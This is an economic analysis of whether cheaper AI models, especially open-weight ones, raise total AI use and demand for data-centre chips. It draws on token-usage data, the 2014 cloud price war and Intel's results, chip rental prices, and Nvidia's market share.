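Between September 2025 and September 2026, American companies' use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold and their use of closed models grew 12.1-fold, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese-language report on the Menlo survey. Use of closed models therefore didn't shrink as open-weight use grew. If open-weight use had grown only as fast as closed use, companies' total use would have been about 9 percent lower. The faster growth of open-weight models therefore added at most about a tenth to total use, and it added nothing if the extra tokens came from tasks that would otherwise have gone to closed models.

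Vercel's figures are consistent with a larger effect. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 29 to 56 percent between June and August. Total use had to grow by 61 percent over those two months for closed models to keep the same volume, and it grew by 59 percent in July alone. So closed-model use probably didn't fall, while open-weight use roughly tripled. This assumes that Vercel defined the shares the same way in both months. Closed-model use might also have grown a good deal without competition from open-weight models, since Vercel's total volume had risen by 29 percent in June.

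Prices at Vercel suggest that some tasks did move. In June, the average price of a token from the leading closed models rose by about 12 percent. Vercel's interpretation is that customers moved their simplest work to open-weight models and kept harder, more expensive work on closed ones. The average would also rise if customers upgraded to better closed models.

At Databricks, the open-weight share reached about 33 percent in September, then levelled off at about 31 percent while OpenAI cut its prices sharply. Le Monde Informatique cautions that the timing doesn't prove the price cuts caused this. If they did, many Databricks customers must see cheap closed models and open-weight ones as substitutes. That is plausible given the prices. In Databricks' programming tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna succeeded as often as Claude Opus 5.5, at 5 cents per task compared with $1.62.

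The best evidence for new tasks is that many companies adapt open-weight models to their own work. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that more than 95 percent of Fireworks' traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. A company can, for instance, train a small model to sort its documents cheaply enough that sorting millions of them is worthwhile. But adaptation doesn't prove that a task is new. For example, the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, but programmers already used closed models for the same kind of work.

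Individuals also use open-weight models for role-play. *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of OpenRouter's 2025 report, says role-play made up more than half of open-weight tokens. People who chat with invented characters for hours are likely to care about price, and Demirer and colleagues found that role-play users mostly chose less capable models. Much of this use might not exist at closed-model prices.

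There is less evidence of new users among American businesses. Ramp reported that AI adoption was growing more slowly in August, while open-weight use on Vercel was growing quickly. One in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, but Vercel sells access to AI, and all of them were already its customers.

Open-weight models reach people whom the large labs serve poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model runs on the phone, so they don't need a signal. These farmers are new users, but they add nothing to demand for data-centre chips.

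### What happened when new models came out

Researchers can look for changes in the use of rival models when a new model is released. If rivals lose about as many tokens as the new model gains, the release has mostly moved existing use. If they don't lose any, it may have brought new use.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, compared three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any comparable model, yet none of those models lost use when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly without an obvious loss elsewhere, though only a free version with usage limits was available to developers at the time.

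Demirer and colleagues, with Fradkin as one of the authors, extended this work to later releases and to Microsoft's cloud, Azure:

| Release | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a similar amount, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No visible loss, and total use grew in step with the new model |
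| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little or no visible loss |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model stopped growing, but not suddenly |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No visible change |
| GPT-4o, on Azure | The share of firms using other popular models fell steeply |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 provide the clearest signs of new use. Both were fast and cheap, and neither was the most capable model available, which fits the view that price limits use. But both are closed models from companies that could afford to charge little, so their success suggests that a low price can bring new use without open weights.

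When total use is growing fast, a before-and-after comparison can easily miss use that a new model takes from its rivals. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's daily volume grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion. At that rate, use rises by about 43 percent in 20 days, the period that Demirer and colleagues show after each release. If an older model would have grown that fast but its use stays level, its use ends up 30 percent lower than it would have been, though the chart shows no decline.

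Some of the apparently new use could also have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A developer who already bought Gemini directly from Google and then switched to OpenRouter would look like a new user. Fradkin explicitly assumes that nothing else of similar importance happened around the time of a model's release, and that the release didn't lead people to join or leave OpenRouter. These assumptions are doubtful for Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI promoted it through partnerships with coding apps.

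### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. Investors feared that if a good model cost so little, American companies wouldn't need so many expensive chips. Martens (2025), in a policy brief for the think tank Bruegel, thought markets had concluded "somewhat prematurely" that small, cheap models would undermine the case for investing in computing.

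Nvidia's sales soon rose, contrary to what the investors had expected. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before its shares fell, about $57 billion in the October quarter of 2025, and $115.8 billion a year after that. An article published by Tufts University a year after R1's release found no slowdown in demand for American AI chips or in data-centre construction.

According to the Tufts article, better AI still needed more chips because reasoning models take a lot of computing and companies kept getting better results from larger training runs. The article cites Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both closed models, as examples. R1 may have encouraged other labs to train reasoning models sooner, but OpenAI had released one before R1.

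To judge whether R1 added to demand, use of the model is a better measure than Nvidia's sales. Chinese AI websites received 2 to 3 percent of visits to leading AI sites in 2024 and as much as 13 percent in February 2025, according to Conversable Economist (2026). If American sites kept all their visits, a rise from 3 to 13 percent would mean total visits grew by about 11 percent. If people visited DeepSeek instead of ChatGPT, total visits grew by less. The figures leave out use by organisations that downloaded the model.

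Many people who tried R1 soon stopped using it. Tunguz (2025) reports that 25 to 35 percent of OpenRouter users who tried R1 or GPT-4o Mini were still using the model after a month, compared with 40 to 50 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This makes R1 poor evidence that a cheap open-weight model raises chip sales, though it is still good evidence that such a model needn't reduce them.

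### China after the price war

DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war in China in May 2024. Later that month, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. Costs couldn't have fallen that much in a few weeks, so the companies must have accepted losses or much thinner margins.

China's National Data Administration estimated that the country used 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 30 trillion a day by the end of June 2025, a roughly 300-fold increase. If every price had fallen by 97 percent and the price elasticity of demand were 1, lower prices would explain a 33-fold increase, and better models and new customers would explain the remaining ninefold increase. However, many people in China used chatbots that were free before and after the price war, so the price they paid did not fall.

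Use outside China also grew quickly. China's 300-fold increase in a year and a half is about 45-fold a year, and Google's monthly token count grew about 49-fold in the year to May 2025. The two totals cover different products and partly different periods, but the similar growth makes it hard to attribute most of China's increase to the price war.

A better model may have done more than lower prices to increase AI use in China. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom* uses Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people use AI in 148 economies, and dates China's boom to DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, eight months after the price war began. Several popular Chinese chatbots were already free by then, so a lower price is unlikely to explain why so many people started using AI then.

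Export controls make China a poor test of chip demand. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, which included the first eight months of the price war, its revenue from China rose by 66 percent to $17.1 billion, while its total revenue more than doubled. In April 2025, the American government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. After that, even a huge increase in Chinese token use could add little to Nvidia's sales.

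Chinese companies could still rent capacity abroad or buy domestic chips from Huawei and others. A separate article in Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese labs also made their models efficient because they couldn't get the largest clusters of chips. Some of China's growth in tokens therefore came from getting more out of each chip.

### Why buyers stay with more expensive models

Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid for a closed model when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. They estimate that moving this use to the better open-weight models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved buyers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The total is uncertain because it is scaled up from OpenRouter's figures, and OpenRouter handled less than 1 percent of the market. Other ways of scaling give savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

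These customers aren't necessarily making a mistake. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty, or distrust of foreign models could explain the customers' choices, but can't tell from the data which matters most. Distrust of foreign models is a plausible reason in the United States, where 89 percent of companies' spending on open-weight models goes to Chinese models.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found other reasons in a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that the many new models had not made competition more even, as some had predicted they would. According to The Decoder, more than a third of the companies preferred closed models. Their technology chiefs said that closed models improved faster, that their companies had too few AI specialists,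 and that they worried about data security.

Closed models are also better at long tasks. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, while either kind can do shorter tasks. The difference matters most where a mistake is expensive. A company that pays an engineer to check a model's work may lose more from one bad answer than it saves by using an open-weight model for a million tokens. On Vercel, Anthropic, whose models are closed, received at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and building apps.

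Demirer and colleagues' data show the same preference for better models on OpenRouter. The benchmark score of the model behind the typical token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price of prompt tokens stayed near $1 per million. A later version of their study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this to the history of personal computers and smartphones, where prices fell modestly while the products got much better.

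For many business customers, then, price isn't the main limit on AI use. They could already pay much less per token and choose not to, so another cheap open-weight model is unlikely to change how much AI they use. Price matters more for role-play, sorting large numbers of documents, and other work where a modest model is good enough.

Customers who won't switch to a cheaper model may still use more of the one they prefer when its price falls. OpenRouter's customers could already buy cheap open-weight models when OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Luna, yet their use of Luna jumped. Some of the increase came from other models, but it suggests that thinner margins on closed models could lead customers to use AI for work that open-weight models haven't attracted.

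## What price competition in cloud computing did to usage and server chips

Cloud computing has a longer price history than AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have rented out ordinary computing capacity for well over a decade, and they fought a price war in 2014. At the time, they were in roughly the position that AI model makers are in now, and Intel, which made most of the processors in their servers, was in roughly the position of Nvidia today.

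### The price war of 2014

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, tracked Amazon's cloud prices, adjusting for the quality of the machines. The price of computing fell by about 7 percent a year between 2009 and 2016. It fell by about 5 percent a year until the end of 2013, while Amazon had few serious competitors, and by more than 10 percent a year after that. The timing suggests that competition contributed to the faster decline. Even the faster rate is well below the 71 percent a year that Zhang and colleagues found for AI.

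The largest round of cuts came in March 2014. On March 25, Google cut prices by 32 percent for computing, 68 percent for storage and 85 percent for a data-analysis tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google drops on a bomb on AWS* (2014). Amazon responded the next day. CRN's *Amazon Slashes Pricing For Several Cloud Services, Launches Workspaces Desktop-As-A-Service* lists cuts of 38 and 30 percent for two newer types of machine and 10 to 40 percent for older ones, effective April 1. Microsoft had promised to match Amazon's prices on basic services, and eWeek's *Microsoft Azure Joins the Cloud Price War* (2014) reports that it cut prices by up to 35 percent for computing and up to 65 percent for storage.

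The price war didn't last. In May 2015, Google announced another price cut of about 40 percent for many computing tasks (Fortune, 2015), but by late 2016 analysts at Deutsche Bank thought price cuts had peaked in early 2014. They found that Amazon's basic services had become 10 to 20 percent cheaper each year since then (Fortune, 2016). Moving data out of a cloud was still very expensive, which made it harder for customers to leave.

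### Cheaper hardware or thinner margins

Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), denied that the March cuts were a response to Google. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon counters Google with its own cloud price cuts* (2014) quotes him as saying that Amazon passes on savings whenever it can reduce its own costs. This was Amazon's 42nd price cut in eight years, so it hadn't needed a rival to start cutting. But AWS's accounts, which Amazon first published a year later, show that much of this cut came out of profit. The figures for 2014 come from Davis (2015), in *Amazon.com Breaks Out AWS Cloud Revenues for First Time in Q1 Report*, and most of those for 2015 come from Amazon (2015); all exclude stock-based pay.

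| Quarter | Sales ($ million) | Growth on a year earlier | Operating income ($ million) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | 1,050 | 69% | 245 | 23% |
| Second, 2014 | 1,005 | 43% | 77 | 8% |
| Third, 2014 | 1,169 | 43% | 98 | 8% |
| Fourth, 2014 | 1,420 | 47% | 240 | 17% |
| First, 2015 | 1,566 | 49% | 264 | 17% |
| Second, 2015 | 1,824 | 81% | 391 | 21% |

The margin fell by two thirds in one quarter and took about a year to recover. The 81 percent growth at the end overstates the improvement because it compares a normal quarter with the one in which the price cuts took effect.

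A rough calculation can separate the two kinds of price cut. Amazon's finance chief, Tom Szkutak, said in Amazon's *Q2 FY2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) that use of AWS grew by close to 90 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2014. Sales grew by 43 percent, so revenue per unit of use fell by about 25 percent. Suppose all of this drop happened in April.

1. Before the cut, each dollar of sales covered 77 cents of costs and 23 cents of profit.
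2. In the second quarter, the same amount of computing sold for 75 cents, of which costs took 69 cents and profit 6 cents. Of the 25-cent cut, about 7 cents came from lower costs and 18 cents from profit.
3. A year later, at the same price of 75 cents, costs would have been 59 cents and profit 16 cents. By then, 18 cents of the cut came from lower costs and only 7 cents from profit.

So the price cuts in the price war came mostly out of margins at first, and later mostly from lower costs. This split is approximate, because some of the fall in price came before April, and AWS had hired thousands of people in the previous year, which would have lowered its margin anyway. AIwire's *AWS Feels The Cloud Price War Pinch* (2014) says it isn't clear what "usage" measures, though Szkutak described it as a proxy for physical volume.

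Kilcioglu and Rao (2016), in *Competition on Price and Quality in Cloud Computing*, explain how a cloud company can rebuild its margin without raising a price. Cloud companies replace their hardware about every three years. A new server can imitate an old machine type using less of its capacity, so the old type costs less to provide, and the margin grows if the price stays the same. In April 2014, Amazon cut prices most on its newest machines. Eventually its oldest type of general-purpose machine cost more than the newest and best one, so customers who hadn't got around to switching paid extra.

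### What customers did with lower prices

Dividing the growth in AWS's use by the fall in price gives a ratio of about 2.3, but like the ratios for tokens, this includes growth that would have happened anyway. Sales just before and after the cut are more informative because less else had time to change. The three companies also cut prices within days of one another, so Amazon's sales should reflect the whole market's response better than if Amazon had cut prices alone.

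AWS's sales had been growing by 69 percent a year. If that had continued, they would have reached about $1,188 million in the second quarter, but they were 15 percent lower. This shortfall implies the following elasticities, depending on how far the average price fell and how fast sales would otherwise have grown:

| Fall in average price | If sales would have grown 69% | If sales would have grown 60% |
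|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.78 |

For the elasticity to reach 1, growth would have had to fall to 43 percent without the price cuts, which seems unlikely in a single quarter. So in the first three months, customers probably used more computing but spent less than they would have at the old prices. The elasticity is close to the short-run range of 0.2 to 0.8 suggested earlier for AI tokens. If Google and Microsoft took customers from Amazon, the whole market responded somewhat more strongly.

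The response to lower prices seems to have grown with time. By the second quarter of 2015, AWS's sales were only 9 percent below what two years of 69 percent growth would have produced, and few businesses grow that fast for that long. But AWS had also added hundreds of new features by then, so price wasn't the only reason for the recovery.

Few researchers have estimated the elasticity of demand for cloud computing. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, studied supply and demand in three parts of the market. They found that demand was "modestly elastic" for public clouds, which normally means an elasticity slightly above 1, and extremely inelastic for buying or renting whole servers. If that is right, a cut in cloud prices would raise chip sales more than a similar cut in server prices.

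Wang, LaRiviere and Kannan (2019), in *Spatial Competition and Missing Data*, had better data but published fewer of their results. They used Microsoft's records of which North American customers chose one of its popular basic machines in 2016, and where those customers were. They had only total revenue for Amazon, so they inferred the rest by assuming that a similar Amazon machine made up the same share of Amazon's sales as the Microsoft machine did of Microsoft's. A Microsoft price cut that October helped them measure how customers respond to price. They withheld the estimates to protect trade secrets, but reported a simulation in which Microsoft cut all its prices by 15 percent. Few customers switched from Amazon in the simulation, and the effect was largest in states where both companies had data centres.

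That result suggests that a price cut by one cloud company took little business from its main rival. It doesn't show how much the cut would increase usage, because the study covers only a customer's first decision to buy, not how much computing the customer then uses.

Price may also have mattered less to companies that hadn't yet moved to the cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud wars* (2016) reports that the firm 451 Research found price hardly entered into the decision to move. Cloud use spread steadily for years after the price war ended. *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) reports that 18 percent of European companies used cloud services in 2014 and 41 percent in 2021. Prices fell throughout, but companies that had never tried the cloud also became less doubtful about it, and a trend this long can't separate the two effects.

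### Intel's sales and profits

Intel's data-centre revenue rose 18 percent to $14.4 billion in 2014, and operating income from that business rose 31 percent, which Intel credited to the growth of cloud computing and big data. Revenue growth sped up after the price cuts, reaching 16 percent year over year in the third quarter and 25 percent in the fourth.

Intel's sales volumes and prices for data-centre products both rose. AIwire's *Intel Reports Record Revenues on Cloud Burst* (2015) says that the number of these products Intel sold rose 15 percent "on an annual basis". If this figure covers the whole year, revenue per unit rose by about 3 percent. If it compares the fourth quarter with a year earlier, revenue per unit rose by about 9 percent. Intel's customers were competing on price, but Intel didn't have to bear part of the cost. Its gross margin for the whole company, including PC chips,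 rose from 59.8 to 63.7 percent.

The theory of double markup predicts this for a chip maker with little competition, but cloud price cuts probably explain only a small part of it. Intel's data-centre revenue rose by about $2.2 billion in 2014. Amazon's total spending on property and equipment, including warehouses and leased equipment, rose by about $2.3 billion in the year to June 2015, and processors are only one part of a server. Google and Microsoft were also buying, but so were many companies outside the price war. Intel had also launched a new generation of server processors in 2014, which would have raised sales and prices by itself.

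Intel's data-centre revenue growth slowed after the good year. Data Center Knowledge reports that Intel expected this revenue to keep growing by about 15 percent a year, but according to Intel's annual results, it grew by 11 percent in 2015 and 8 percent in 2016, even though AWS was growing several times as fast.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

Cloud margins never stayed thin for long. Many people had expected them to, because the big cloud companies bought similar hardware and offered similar machines. Kilcioglu and Rao, one of whom worked at Microsoft, ran the same job on two providers' machines. On the largest machines, one provider took 361 seconds and charged 8.0 cents, while the other took 309 seconds and charged 8.6 cents. Customers on a budget could choose the first and customers in a hurry could choose the second, so both companies could charge more than cost.

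Anthropic's margin rose after it cut the price of Opus, as Amazon's did in 2015, and the best AI models differ from one another more than rented machines do. The cloud record is therefore good evidence about a price war that lasts a few quarters, but it can't show what years of thin margins would do.

Cloud companies bought servers mainly to meet customers' demand and had no equivalent of training a model, so their reinvestment share was close to zero. Thinner margins could therefore raise demand for chips even at an elasticity of 0.4. For a lab like OpenAI, thinner margins would probably reduce total spending on chips at an elasticity that low.

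However, Amazon's investment held up when its cloud profits fell. In the year to June 2015, it spent 7 percent more on property and equipment than the year before, and the value of equipment it acquired through capital leases, a form of borrowing, rose 73 percent. Amazon could rely on cash from its retail business, and Google and Microsoft had far more money than Amazon, but independent AI labs have no such business to fund them.

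The most important difference for chip unit sales is that cloud computing replaced servers that companies already owned. Economists expected this from the start. *Let's Switch to the Cloud* said firms would replace large fixed investments in IT with variable spending on cloud services. Sharing servers also reduces the number needed. If 100 companies each own a server that is busy 15 percent of the time, a cloud that keeps its servers busy 60 percent of the time can do the same work with 25. Use then has to quadruple before the chip maker sells as many processors as before. The actual reduction was smaller because cloud customers often left rented machines idle, but it helps explain how AWS's use could grow by 90 percent in a year when Intel's unit sales grew by 15 percent.

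This problem is smaller for AI because most companies never owned AI chips, so new AI use replaces few existing ones. Inference providers do share chips among customers by processing many requests together, and if their chips are partly idle, they can handle the extra use from a price cut without ordering more until those chips are busy. Growth in AI use caused by thinner margins should therefore add more to chip orders than similar growth in cloud use did, as long as the computing needed per token doesn't fall at the same time.

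Intel's profits are the least reliable part of the parallel between cloud computing and AI. Intel kept its pricing power in 2014 because cloud companies had few other places to buy server processors. It was already making custom chips for its largest customers, including one for a new type of AWS machine. Growth in cloud computing then made Amazon a large enough buyer to justify the cost of designing its own server processor, Graviton, which it introduced in 2018. Nvidia's largest customers have reached that stage much earlier, so even if an AI price war increased chip sales, Nvidia might keep less of the profit than Intel did.

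## Which chip makers gain, and whether supply lets them

Cheaper AI can raise chip sales only if chip makers can produce more chips, and in 2026 they couldn't keep up with demand. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in July that it wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably wouldn't in 2027.

Output is hard to raise because a few suppliers have to expand together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. TSMC also packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI thought this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Finished chips also need electricity, which Global Data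 Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) still called the bottleneck that November.

Supply is nevertheless growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

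The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. The agent measure also includes memory and communication between chips, which are better in newer systems. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which lets AI use grow without a matching increase in chip sales.

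### Rents for AI chips

Despite this growth in supply, the rents neoclouds charge for AI chips rose by 48 percent in the year to November 2026. CoreWeave raised rents by 30 to 50 percent on renewed leases. Tunguz cites a Silicon Data article for both figures. The article covers Hopper and Ampere, two older generations of Nvidia chips, so rents for the newest chips may have moved differently.

Earlier figures show how quickly the market tightened. In the table, "spot" means renting at the current market price without a long contract.

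| Chip and type of rental | Period | Dollars per chip-hour | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.70 to 2.35 | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, spot | November 2025 to January 2026 | 2.71 to 3.12 | +15% | *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* |
| H200, Amazon's list price | Early 2026 | 4.33 to 4.98 | +15% | *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* |
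| B200, spot | Early March to mid-April 2026 | 2.31 to 4.95 | +114% | Tunguz |

Many people had expected rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, to fall once Nvidia shipped large numbers of its newer Blackwell chips, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026). CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee said the company's prices even for Ampere chips, an older design from about 2020, rose during 2025, PC Gamer reports.

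SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives several reasons for the surge in GPU rents in early 2026. Demand for Anthropic's Claude had soared, people had found many more uses for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, and labs were spending newly raised money on chips. The wider use of open models fits the view that cheap models raise demand for chips, but the labs' spending fits the view that investors' money does, so the rise in rents doesn't show which matters more. Tunguz also found that jumps in B200 rents coincided with the release of major new models, which suggests that model quality drove some of the demand.

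SemiAnalysis, which also helps labs find chips to rent, argues that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so chip rents could rise much further before customers cut back. If most current uses return that much, customers would keep them at a higher price but wouldn't expand them much at a lower one. Extra use would have to come from tasks that aren't yet worth the price.

### Who keeps the gain in a shortage

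When chips are scarce, thinner margins for model makers may not make AI any cheaper. In the earlier example with one model maker, AI sells for 80 per unit, a chip costs 60, and customers buy 20 units. Suppose the chip maker can't produce more than 20 chips. If many model makers now compete, they bid up the price of a chip to 80. Customers still pay 80 and buy 20 units, so adoption doesn't change, and the 400 that the model maker used to earn goes to whoever sells the chips. Cournot described this case, in which cheaper copper raises the price of zinc when zinc producers can't expand.

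If Nvidia keeps its price at 60, chip owners collect the 400 through higher rents. Nvidia's accounts suggest that something like this happened in 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. If it had raised its prices by 48 percent, in line with rents, and its costs had stayed the same, the margin would have been about 82 percent. The actual increase implies that prices rose only about 6 percent more than costs. Nvidia's revenue doubled mostly because it sold more computing power.

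Nvidia may take a larger share later. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing strategy for its next financial year. Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion.

Other suppliers have already raised their prices. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four and five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new capacity, which made the shortage worse. So for a time, high demand made equipment expensive enough to hold back some chip purchases.

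When chip rents rise, cloud companies with short contracts gain first, because they can soon charge the higher rate. CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity far in advance. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts its backlog of signed contracts at about $132.5 billion, some ten times its expected 2026 revenue. Higher rents therefore help it only as old contracts end or new capacity opens. Its third-quarter revenue was 168 percent higher than a year earlier, but interest payments still left it with a loss.

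Model makers with long contracts also benefit when rents rise, because they keep paying the old rents while competitors pay the new ones. Anthropic paid both in the third quarter, and its expensive short-term computing reduced its margin.

### Who gets the chips

A shortage also affects which customers get chips. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs will commit to three years or more, while inference providers refuse to sign for more than one year and would rather go without. Cloud companies prefer long contracts because lenders charge less to finance chips that a customer has already agreed to pay for. They can also ask customers to pay in advance. According to Global Data Center Hub, CoreWeave took in $2.1 billion of customer advances in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations generated, and expects $9 billion in prepayments.

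These terms suit labs with high margins or generous investors. A provider that earns a few cents on each dollar of open-weight tokens it sells can't easily pay in advance, and signing a five-year contract is a large risk when prices may halve within a year. Thin margins could therefore leave the most price-competitive companies with the fewest chips, at least until supply catches up. Before late 2025, neoclouds had plenty of spare capacity and competed on price to keep their chips busy, so a small provider would have had much less trouble getting chips.

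### Whose chips run which models

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about half of them, but that its chips provided more than 66 percent of the total computing power. Google came second, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 chips account for about $48 billion of $60 billion in spending, or 80 percent. They provided about 73 percent of the computing power, because a dollar spent on Google's or Amazon's chips bought more. Older estimates aren't comparable. Contrary Research's *Cracks in NVIDIA's Compute Monopoly* (2024) gave Nvidia 95 percent of the market, but didn't specify whether that included chips cloud companies make for themselves.

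Google's share has probably grown since. Broadcom, which supplies most of the TPUs in these estimates, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as Broadcom's TPU shipments the quarter before. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole industry sold the equivalent of 4 to 6 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales doubled over the next nine months, in line with the trend, Broadcom's TPUs made up between a sixth and a quarter of the computing power sold in the third quarter.

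Some leading closed models depend heavily on these other chips. Google runs Gemini on TPUs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at a single Amazon site, out of a total of perhaps a million or more. Anthropic also rents TPUs and Nvidia chips. But OpenAI's capacity was almost entirely Nvidia chips.

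Many smaller companies run open-weight models, mostly on Nvidia chips. Activant Capital describes neoclouds as selling a commodity, "access to the same Nvidia chips everyone wants". The AI Report's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Platform Delivers Up to 50x Performance Gains* lists Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks and Together AI among the inference providers that use Blackwell. The list comes from Nvidia and doesn't show how much of these providers' work runs on other chips, but small companies don't have chips of their own design to use instead.

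### Why Nvidia would want many model makers

Nvidia can therefore gain when AI use moves to models that rely more on its chips, even if total use stays the same. Suppose Nvidia supplies 40 percent of the computing behind one closed model and 90 percent of the computing behind open-weight models. If customers move 5 percent of the world's AI computing from the closed model to open-weight ones, Nvidia's share of the total rises by 2.5 percentage points. If its share started at 66 percent, its sales would rise by nearly 4 percent.

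On the same assumptions, moving about 2 percent of the world's AI computing to Nvidia's chips would repay the company's planned spending on open models, even if those models added nothing to total demand.

But Nvidia gains nothing in this way when a customer leaves OpenAI for an open-weight model that runs on the same kind of chip. It benefits from having many model makers mainly if the alternative is a market dominated by Google and Anthropic. It also doesn't need those model makers to earn thin margins, because ten profitable labs that bought only Nvidia chips would be at least as good for it and would have more money for training.

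Demand for AI computing may be shifting toward OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of 2025, the two companies together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 percent and expanded by a third more each year than the rest of the world, their share would double in about two and a half years. Much of Anthropic's growth will use Amazon's and Google's chips rather than Nvidia's. In April 2026 it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google, though it also added CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips.

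### Huawei, phones and cheaper chips

Cheap models could also send demand to Nvidia's competitors. Chinese labs release many of the most popular open-weight models, and they could tune future ones to work best on Huawei's Ascend chips. Growing use of those models within China would then benefit Huawei more than Nvidia.

So far, Huawei is too small for this to make much difference worldwide. It made about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. About 10 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including that from chips made there. Even in China, many companies want Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third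 of the country's total.

Nvidia lost Chinese sales mainly because of American export controls. When it could legally sell chips designed for China, these chips made up around 15 percent of its sales, according to Epoch AI. Providers outside China can download Chinese models and adapt them to whatever chips they already have, so these models may well add to Nvidia's sales there.

Small models that run on phones and laptops don't use data-centre chips, but they reduce demand for those chips by less than their share of tokens. If small models produced 20 percent of data-centre tokens and needed a tenth as much chip time per token as other models, moving them all to phones and laptops would cut the chip time used in data centres by only about 2.4 percent. The loss would be larger if phones and laptops became able to run models that now need a data centre.

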